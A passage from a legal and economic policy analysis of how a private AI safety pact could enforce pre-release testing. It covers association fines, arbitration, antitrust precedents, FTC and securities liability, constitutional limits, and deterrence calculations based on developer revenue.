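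American associations fine their members. In 2014, the National Basketball Association fined team owner Donald Sterling $2.5 million, the most its constitution allowed, for racist remarks. Courts usually treat an association's rules as a contract that each member accepts by joining. They tend to leave discipline to the association if it follows its own rules, acts in good faith and gives the accused a fair hearing. According to *Between Contract and Command*, an article in the Wayne Law Review, FINRA's authority over brokers rests partly on the same idea, since firms accept its jurisdiction when they apply to join. The article nevertheless proposes that the SEC or a federal court decide afresh on severe penalties such as expulsion.

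Courts may defer to a basketball league but still refuse to enforce an AI association's $300 million fine. Arbitration would improve the association's chances. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, clear bias or arbitrators exceeding their powers, but ordinarily not because the arbitrators got the law wrong. A developer that had agreed to arbitrate would therefore find it hard to reargue in court that its fine was an unenforceable penalty. If the pact also specified Swiss law and a Swiss tribunal, an international treaty would oblige US courts to enforce the award, with a few exceptions. The developer would certainly invoke the exception for awards that offend public policy, but US courts read it narrowly.

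The members could also ask a tribunal to order a developer to withhold an untested model. Such an order might be more useful than a fine, because it would stop the release before anyone was harmed. The tribunal would have to act within days, and the other members would have to learn of the planned release in time.

### Three antitrust cases

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses business because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times its loss. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the clearest cases.

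The Supreme Court has ruled against a private body that judged and punished businesses in its industry, the Fashion Originators' Guild. American dress designers formed the Guild in the 1930s, when the law did not protect their designs from copying. Its members made more than 60% of the women's garments that sold wholesale for $10.75 or more, and they refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran its own trial and appeal tribunals, audited its members' books and fined members who sold to a banned shop. More than 12,000 retailers signed up, over half of them under threat of losing their supplies.

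In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court unanimously held the Guild's boycott unlawful. It described the Guild as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts, and said that it had trespassed on the powers of Congress. The Guild wanted to prove that copying was harmful and its response reasonable, but the Court held that such proof would not have made the boycott lawful, even if copying had been illegal.

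The Guild shared many features with a pact that works, including inspectors, judges, fines and a loss of business for offenders. The important difference is that the Guild used its members' combined power against outsiders, controlling shops that had no part in founding it and keeping cheaper competitors out of them. A pact that fined only its own members for skipping a test would be much easier to defend. If the members also persuaded the big cloud companies to refuse service to any developer outside the pact, their conduct would come uncomfortably close to the Guild's.

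*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned a private body that Congress had told to regulate itself. In 1959, the Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms run by Harold Silver, who needed the lines to trade. It refused to tell him why or give him a hearing. The Supreme Court said such a boycott would have been illegal *per se* in an ordinary industry. The Exchange's duty to regulate itself excused some collective action, but only as much as the securities laws needed in order to work. The Exchange lost because punishing a firm without notice, reasons or a hearing was not necessary for that purpose.

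The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office supply shops in the Pacific Northwest bought stock together through a cooperative. In 1978, it expelled one of them, Pacific, without a hearing. The cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, while Pacific believed the real reason was its own wholesale business. The Court held that the expulsion was not illegal *per se*, even without a hearing. For the *per se* rule to apply, an expelled member would need to show that the group had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed. Otherwise, courts would apply the rule of reason.

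### Delaying a release or expelling a member

If the members agree that nobody will release a more capable model before July, they are limiting what they sell and how fast they improve it, which is close to what a cartel does. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits of this sort in November 2026. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) calls such a private agreement the one solution that is unlikely to work, although he allows that a powerful enough threat might persuade a court. He reasons that profit-seeking competitors would choose the most profitable pace rather than the one that was best for everyone.

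Safety is a limited defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

Suppose instead that nobody may release a model until it has passed an agreed test. The test may still delay a release, but each developer can sell its model as soon as it passes. Hovenkamp thinks courts would treat a properly run standards body leniently, as they have for most of a century. He cites *Eliason*, a case about standards for commercial refrigerators, in which the maker of a rejected design had to show either discrimination or a plainly unreasonable scheme. He also notes that members of a standards body may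 agree not to use a product that the body has found unsafe.

Courts have found antitrust violations where competitors manipulated a standards body, and the body itself can be liable. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised a vote against plastic conduit regardless of its merits. In *Hydrolevel*, a rival's false statements led an engineering society to disapprove of a company's product. An AI pact could be abused in a similar way if a founding member's staff helped write the test that a competitor's model had to pass. Objective criteria, outside evaluators and an appeals process would reduce both the risk of abuse and the legal risk.

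Expulsion from SAFA as planned would probably be lawful because an expelled developer could go on selling its models, but for the same reason the threat of expulsion would barely deter a developer. If customers and insurers came to insist on membership, losing it would do much more harm, and a court applying *Northwest Stationers* would scrutinize the expulsion much more closely. Raising V, the value of membership in the deterrence condition, therefore also raises the antitrust risk. The members could reduce that risk by admitting any developer that met the standards and by giving an accused member notice, reasons and a hearing. Each insurer or customer should also decide for itself whether to require membership.

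Even existing cooperation worries some commentators. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model to secure their software. An article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, argued that this might look like a joint refusal to deal with outsiders. That seems a stretch if Anthropic alone chose who got access, since a company can normally choose its own customers. The article's worry about 40 powerful firms exchanging technical information is more plausible.

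### An exemption or official approval

The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves, but that instruction would not protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices and gone along with it. The Court held that only Congress could grant immunity, and that informal approval was no defence.

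A 2004 law already gives standards bodies limited antitrust protection. A body that notifies the government is judged under the rule of reason and owes only single damages if it loses. To qualify, it must have open, balanced and fair procedures, which a body controlled by three founders might struggle to show. The law does not protect the companies taking part, so a rival could still sue Google or OpenAI for triple damages.

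Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Either would reassure a company's lawyers, but neither binds a rival that sues, a state attorney general or, in practice, a later administration. Anthropic has asked for this kind of guidance, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and Lawfare reports that developers fear antitrust scrutiny if they cooperate on safety.

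Only a statute could make an otherwise illegal agreement lawful. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt the sharing of threat information. Such an exemption would let developers warn one another about an attack, but it would not cover fines, expulsions or an agreed slowdown.

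The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies without a formal exemption. One warned of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If that is right, guidance could reduce the legal risk of a testing rule but could not protect an agreement to slow down. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

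A US exemption would also leave European competition law untouched, so a pact that covered sales in Europe would need a separate answer there.

### Public promises and the Federal Trade Commission

A developer's public statements can create legal duties even if no contract binds it. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said or omitted something that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that mattered to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

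The FTC has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. It accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it, and in 2012 it obtained an order against such conduct. Facebook paid no fine then, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. In 2019, after the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. A developer that broke a safety promise could similarly face only an order the first time, but the order would make the promise a legal duty, with heavy penalties for breaking it.

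The FTC can also act against false claims of membership. Under Privacy Shield, an arrangement for moving personal data from Europe to the United States, companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. The FTC took action against companies that falsely claimed to take part. If a developer advertised that it followed SAFA's testing rules but skipped the tests, the FTC could take action on the same legal theory, whatever powers SAFA itself had.

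Vague promises are as hard for the FTC to enforce as for anyone else. Anthropic has a public page describing how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a claim that would be difficult to prove false. A developer could also announce that it was ending a promise, and the FTC could then do little about its later conduct unless it could show that the conduct was unfair. Unfairness does not require a promise, but it does require substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

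In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

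A subpoena is a way of gathering evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law. The FTC may close the inquiry, settle or sue. If it published a finding about safety claims, every developer would learn which kinds of promise carry legal risk.

Others can also use consumer law. The day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies are developing technology they know they cannot reliably control, and quotes their own executives' warnings as evidence. The groups want a court order rather than damages. Their case does not depend on any pact, and its claims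 are so far only allegations.

### False statements to shareholders

Investors have stronger remedies than consumers for a false statement. Under the main rule against securities fraud, shareholders can recover their losses if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and the share price fell when the truth came out. Those who buy shares in a public offering have an easier claim, because the company is liable for an important falsehood in the registration statement, the document filed for the offering, even if it made an honest mistake.

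Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures and warns of "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The State of AI, a commentary site, notes that such warnings carry legal liability in a prospectus but not in an interview. But a frank warning mainly protects the company, because investors cannot easily complain about a danger it disclosed, so securities law gives a developer a reason to describe its risks accurately but not to reduce them.

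A warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2018, Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had already found a flaw that exposed its social network users' data. A federal appeals court let shareholders pursue the main part of their case, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI developer might face a similar claim if it warned that its models "could" escape a test when one already had.

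General statements of good intentions carry less legal risk for a company. In 2017, the same court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it, because the judges thought the code described aspirations. A developer could make the same argument about a promise to "prioritise safety", but would struggle to make it about a statement that an outside evaluator had tested its latest model.

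Shareholder suits are a poor substitute for a sanctions body. They compensate investors, not the people an unsafe model hurts, and only if the share price falls when the truth comes out.

### Whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional

A statute that made membership compulsory could solve the antitrust problem, but it would raise a constitutional one. Congress may not give government power to a private body without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two coal cases. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers agree with miners on wages and hours that bound smaller competitors. Four years later, it upheld a revised law under which producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

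The law professor Kevin Frazier has examined whether a FINRA for AI would pass this test. In the abstract of his paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts much of the case for private experts. Government has less expertise than the developers and moves slowly, and other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. But he thinks supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers or how often such schemes have failed.

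In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, a Cato Institute article, Frazier (2026) argues that a pact's legal force depends on what the body running it does. Publishing a test that developers may ignore raises few problems. The more a body can force on unwilling companies, the more government supervision, fair procedure and court review it needs. Frazier would therefore leave testing and audits to private bodies but give a federal agency the final decision on penalties and bans. Between these two roles, a hybrid body might use published criteria to issue provisional certificates or recommend repairs.

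Frazier sees a dilemma in this, because loose supervision leaves public power unaccountable while tight supervision causes delays. To limit the delays, he would have Congress set deadlines for the agency's review, decide whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal, and send challenges to one designated court. CAISI would set a common minimum standard for his preferred network of specialised evaluators and decide which models count as frontier models.

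The dilemma may be milder for rules than for punishments. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculated figures and a federal agency approved them. The agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", was enough because nothing took effect without it. On that reasoning, an agency could approve new AI tests within days. But the case did not involve fining or excluding anyone.

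Federal appeals courts disagree about how much control a government agency must have over a private body that punishes people. Congress gave a private horseracing authority power to investigate and fine people in the sport, and let the FTC review its penalties afterwards. The Fifth Circuit held this unconstitutional because the FTC could not stop an investigation or a charge at the outset. The Sixth Circuit upheld it because the FTC could review sanctions and write rules restraining the authority. As of early September 2026, the Supreme Court had been asked to hear both cases but had not decided whether to do so. If it adopted the Fifth Circuit's view, a private body enforcing an AI pact might need an agency's permission before opening a case.

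FINRA's experience is more encouraging. According to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, Alpine Securities, a broker that FINRA tried to expel, argued that FINRA is either a private body with too much power or a part of government that must follow the constitutional rules for government bodies. Alpine won an early ruling against immediate expulsion. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner. An AI body could include the same safeguards in its rules from the start.

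### A fine for releasing an untested model

Suppose a pact contained this clause: "A member that releases a frontier model before an approved evaluator has completed the agreed tests on the final version shall pay the association $300 million." A member skips the tests, tells customers and investors that it ran them, and refuses to pay.

| Route | Who could act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US contract law | The association | The court probably refuses the fine as a penalty, unless $300 million is a reasonable estimate of loss |
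| Swiss contract law | The association | The member owes the fine without proof of loss, but a judge must reduce it if it is excessive |
| Arbitration | The association | If the arbitrators award the fine, a US court will probably enforce it |
| Antitrust law | The government or an injured company, including the member | The clause probably survives if the tests are objective, prompt and open to all |
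| FTC Act | The FTC | An order against the false claim, with fines if the member breaks the order |
| Securities law | Shareholders | Damages if the lie was deliberate or reckless and its exposure lowered the share price |
| Constitutional law | The member | No objection to a voluntary pact; if the law makes membership compulsory, an agency must at least be able to review the fine |

The obvious way to make the fine enforceable under US contract law would be to tie it to the other members' losses. If they expected an untested release to cost them $120 million in sales, they could set the fine at $120 million and explain the estimate in the contract. But that explanation would be written evidence that the fine protects their sales from a faster competitor, and an antitrust plaintiff would quote it in court. They could instead count only the costs of investigating the release and testing the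 model late, which might come to $20 million. That figure is much easier to defend under both contract and antitrust law, but it is only a fifth of the $100 million the developer gained by skipping the tests.

Arbitration under Swiss law avoids most of this conflict, because the association would not need to present the fine as compensation for lost sales. The members would still have to limit the clause to testing and give no one the power to hold back a model that had passed. For every release, each member should also publicly confirm which version the evaluator tested and when. The FTC or shareholders could then take legal action over a false confirmation, even if the association never collected its fine.

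## Whether penalties could outweigh the gain from breaking or leaving a pact

Even if the courts enforce a fine, it will deter a company only if the expected cost of a breach exceeds the gain. AI companies have grown so fast that fines the size of those in older industries would hardly affect them.

### Fines against AI revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The quarter had 92 days, so the company took in about $7.7 million an hour:

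**$17 billion ÷ (92 × 24 hours) = $7.7 million an hour**

A fine of $10 million, roughly the most that a Swiss bank can owe under its agreement, equals 1.3 hours of revenue:

**$10 million ÷ $7.7 million an hour = 1.3 hours**

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals less than eight minutes of that revenue. FINRA fined Robinhood about 6% of a year's revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $4.1 billion.

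Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had an operating loss in the same quarter, so a fine would hurt more than the comparison with revenue suggests. But a company that is losing money also has more reason to release its models quickly. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. That $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current pace, so leaving a finished model unsold for a month is expensive.

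### What an early release might be worth

No developer publishes the value of releasing a model a month early, but OpenAI's sales allow a rough estimate. In *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, the data vendor TickerTrends (2026) estimated that OpenAI's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) rose by $5.94 billion between 27 August and 24 September, from $44.50 billion to $50.44 billion. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during that period, on 3 September.

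The estimate needs three assumptions:

1. The new model caused the whole rise.
2. Skipping the required tests brings the release forward by one month, about as long as the review that Hassabis proposed.
3. Half of the extra revenue is left after the cost of running the model.

One month of the extra revenue is $5.94 billion ÷ 12, or $495 million. The gain from skipping the tests is half of that, about $250 million.

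The first assumption is probably too generous. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, about the same pace as in those four weeks, so some of the rise might have come without a new model. TickerTrends may also overestimate OpenAI's sales. It put annualised revenue at $56.25 billion in late November, while Landymore gives $50 billion for the end of that month.

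However, the estimate leaves out customers who choose the first good model and then stay with it. GPT-6.2 shows how much they can matter. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after the third quarter, largely because the model disappointed customers, and by the end of November it was 20%, or about $12.5 billion a year, below what the company had hoped for. That shortfall is twice the rise in September.

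The table therefore includes two larger gains. The second row assumes that the developer saves three months instead of one. The third adds customers who bring in $1 billion a year and stay for three years, again assuming that half of the revenue is left after costs. Each fine is the gain divided by the chance of being caught and punished, so the actual fine would have to be slightly higher to outweigh the gain. The table leaves out lost reputation and the value of membership.

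| Head start | Gain | Fine at 10% detection | Fine at 50% | Fine at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $250 million | $2.5 billion | $500 million | $278 million |
| Three months | $750 million | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $833 million |
| Three months, with lasting customers | $2.25 billion | $22.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

With a 10% chance of detection, deterring even a one-month head start would take a fine of about two weeks of Anthropic's revenue. The largest fine in the table exceeds Anthropic's revenue for the whole quarter. OpenAI might be unable to pay a fine that large. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

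Fines deter breaches much more effectively when detection is likely. A pact could copy the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current revenue pace. That would deter a member from breaching the pact to gain a one-month or three-month head start if the chance of being caught were 50%, but would deter neither if it were 10%. Members that refuse to accept multibillion-dollar fines could get the same deterrence from smaller ones if they gave auditors enough access to catch most breaches.

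### Penalties other than fines

On the day of the White House Accord, Trump told reporters that the signatories were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's text gives them no way to punish one another, but a stricter pact could use several penalties besides fines.

| Penalty | Who would have to act | Why they might not |
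|---|---|---|
| Publishing the breach | The sanctions body | A scandal at one founder embarrasses the others, and offenders cooperate less if they expect publicity |
| Loss of insurance | Commercial insurers, or a mutual insurer owned by the developers | They lose a large customer, or the mutual's members fear the same treatment later |
| Loss of computing power | Cloud companies and chip makers | They lose sales and risk an antitrust case |
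| Loss of government contracts | Federal agencies | They want the best models, and politics may influence the choice |
| Forfeiting a deposit | The sanctions body and the bank that holds the money | The bank would obey the contract, but members may never agree to pay in |

Publicizing a violation is the cheapest of these penalties to impose, but it costs the offender money only if customers, investors or staff react. Losing insurance may not hurt a company that can pay for ordinary accidents itself and could never buy enough cover for a catastrophe anyway.

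Losing access to computing power would do far more damage, since a developer without chips cannot train or sell models. But the suppliers would be turning away some of their biggest customers. Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, for example, is future income for its suppliers. They would also be breaking their own contracts unless those contracts allowed them to suspend service after a ruling by the sanctions body.

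This penalty would also affect some developers more than others. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so no cloud company could cut it off. Anthropic rents computing power, some of it from Google, and if Google stopped supplying it, Anthropic would suspect its competitor's motives. Nvidia could refuse to sell chips, but other companies sell them too, including its rival AMD. AMD's head, Lisa Su, attended the White House lunch, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but AMD has not signed the Accord.

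The US government has already excluded one AI developer, though for keeping restrictions on its models, not for breaking a safety promise. In February 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's revenue still rose about thirteenfold in the first nine months of the year, to $33.2 billion, so losing the government's business was not decisive. On the day of the Accord, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Such a board could recommend excluding careless developers, but a developer in favour with the president might expect an exception.

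A deposit avoids the need to persuade outsiders. Each member would deposit, say, $500 million with a bank when it joined, and the bank would give the money to the association if the sanctions body found a breach, so the association would not have to sue for it. An American judge might still treat the forfeiture as an unlawful penalty, but the offender would have to bring the case.

Deposits could also make it harder to leave. The contract could let the bank hold a former member's deposit for a year, and the company would forfeit it if it released an untested model in that time. Everyone would see the company resign, so the chance of detection would be close to 100%, and losing the $500 million deposit would outweigh the $250 million gain from a one-month head start. But a company could still wait out the year, recover its deposit and skip the tests on every later model.

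Honest members would also pay for this protection. A developer that borrowed the $500 million at 8% and earned 4% interest on the deposit would pay a net $20 million a year. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public, could easily afford that, but a small developer could not, so a fair pact would set the deposit as a share of revenue.

### Who has joined and who has not

None of these penalties affects a company that never joined. In September 2026, the two main arrangements covered different groups.

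| Company | White House Accord | SAFA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Founders |
| Meta | Signed | Not a founder, and not expected in the first evaluations |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Signed | Not founders |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Attended the lunch but did not sign | Not founders |
| Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Did not sign | Not founders |

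Others may join SAFA later. 李 reports that many developers of open-source models would also be left out of the first evaluations, although SAFA's standards might apply to them once their models were capable enough. Microsoft is absent even though it founded the Frontier Model Forum with the same three companies. A person who had worked with the forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern about risks.

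Zuckerberg first discussed the idea for the Accord with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He described the Accord as one "that the whole industry could come to", but no Chinese developer signed it.

Among the absent companies, Microsoft and Amazon sell other developers' models through their clouds, so a pact would cover part of what they offer even if they stayed out. But they also develop their own models, and a pact that relied on cloud companies to cut off offenders would need both of them. Chinese developers, also absent, compete directly with the members, and many let anyone download their models. Members of an American pact would have almost no way to penalize these developers, since they do not depend on American insurers or government contracts.

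A single capable non-member can make compliance much more expensive. Suppose a member with Anthropic's revenue delays a release by a month to run the tests. If all its rivals do the same, the delay costs it the $250 million estimated above. If a non-member releases an equally good model during that month and takes 1% of the member's customers for a year, the member also loses $680 million in revenue. Assuming half of that revenue would have gone on costs the member now avoids, it loses $340 million in profit, and the total cost of testing rises to $590 million. At 50% detection, the fine needed to deter the member from skipping the tests rises from $500 million to about $1.2 billion.

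The non-member's model must be good enough to win those customers. A cheap model that is a year behind may attract companies that want to save money, but not those that need the most capable system. Whether a pact can hold without Chinese companies also depends on what it requires. Reporting an incident delays nothing, so members can do it even if Chinese companies do not. An agreed slowdown would be much harder to sustain if Chinese companies did not take part.

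### When a conditional promise is stable

A developer can reduce its exposure by promising to test only as long as its rivals do. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to test their next model or skip the tests. The table gives hypothetical payoffs in millions of dollars, A's first and B's second, compared with what each would earn if both skipped.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
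| **A tests** | 300, 300 | −400, 500 |
| **A skips** | 500, −400 | 0, 0 |

Each company gains $300 million if both test, because an accident at either would hurt both. But whatever B does, A earns more by skipping. If B tests, skipping brings A $500 million instead of $300 million. If B skips, A avoids a $400 million loss by skipping too. B has the same incentives, so without a pact the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and end up worse off than if both had tested.

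A fine on whichever company breaks the promise first can change this. If half of violations are detected, a $500 million fine costs the offender $250 million on average. A then earns $250 million by skipping tests while B tests, less than the $300 million it earns by testing. The promise is stable as long as the expected penalty exceeds $200 million, which is how much more A would earn by skipping than by testing if there were no fine.

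The fine does not remove the risk that the pact collapses. If A expects B to skip testing, A will skip it too, because it would otherwise lose $400 million and the pact excuses a company that responds to another's breach. A false rumour could therefore end the agreement. To prevent this, the contract could require A to keep testing until the sanctions body has confirmed that B broke its promise. It could also take effect only once every company on a named list had signed, so that no company was bound before the others.

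Sam Altman took more of a risk on 23 September 2026 when, Stan reports, he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. If OpenAI slowed down alone, it would be in the same position as the company that tests while its rival skips testing.

The promise can also hold without a fine, as among the diamond dealers, if the companies expect to face the same choice with many future models. If one breach ended testing for good, A would gain more by testing when 300/(1 − q) exceeds 500, where q is the chance of another round. That requires q to be above 40%. But if B discovers the breach only after A has skipped the tests on two models, A gains 500 twice, and q must be above 63%. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach, and a fast developer might release another model in that time.

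A capable non-member makes the promise harder to sustain. If it takes so many customers that joint testing is worth only $150 million to each company, the expected penalty must exceed $350 million to deter a breach. If there is no fine but breaches are detected immediately, the chance of another round must be above 70%.

### Whether anyone would punish a company that left

Losing even a small share of its customers could outweigh what a developer gains by leaving a pact. OpenAI earns about $50 billion a year. If 1% of its business went elsewhere for a year, it would lose $500 million in revenue, or $250 million after costs, which is as much as it would gain from a one-month head start. Investors could do more damage. Landymore puts Anthropic's value when it went public at $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $15 billion.

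People who expect such a reaction can point to the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. After OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, some users deleted ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Altman also seemed to think safety mattered to investors. Basu reports that Altman delayed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned".

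OpenAI's sales suggest that most customers care more about how well a model works than about security. The company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, at the start of a quarter in which its revenue grew by half. Growth stopped only after GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the two. Some businesses may have reacted late to the security failures, since they often buy AI under long contracts. But the OpenAI insiders who explained the slowdown blamed the new model.

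Investors have been similarly forgiving. Basu notes that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion despite its warning of existential risks. OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in the same week that The New York Times reported that it had ignored safety warnings. OpenAI later had trouble raising money, but by then it also had large losses and flat sales. Shareholders might even welcome a company leaving a pact if they expected this to help it release better models sooner.

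In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, which was the closest thing to leaving a pact that year. The company's rapid growth in 2026 suggests that few customers punished it for this, though many probably never heard of the change. Leaving a pact with named members and a public list of breaches would attract more attention.

Employees may be harder to ignore, because a developer cannot quickly replace its best researchers. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits in the Pentagon dispute. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned over fears of uncontrolled AI, according to the outlet that published 李's report. Yet OpenAI's executives could ignore internal warnings and still release new models. Many employees own shares in their company, so they also gain from an early release. The loss of one worried researcher would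 not stop a developer from leaving a pact, but if the team that trains its next model quit, the delay might be longer than the month it hoped to gain.
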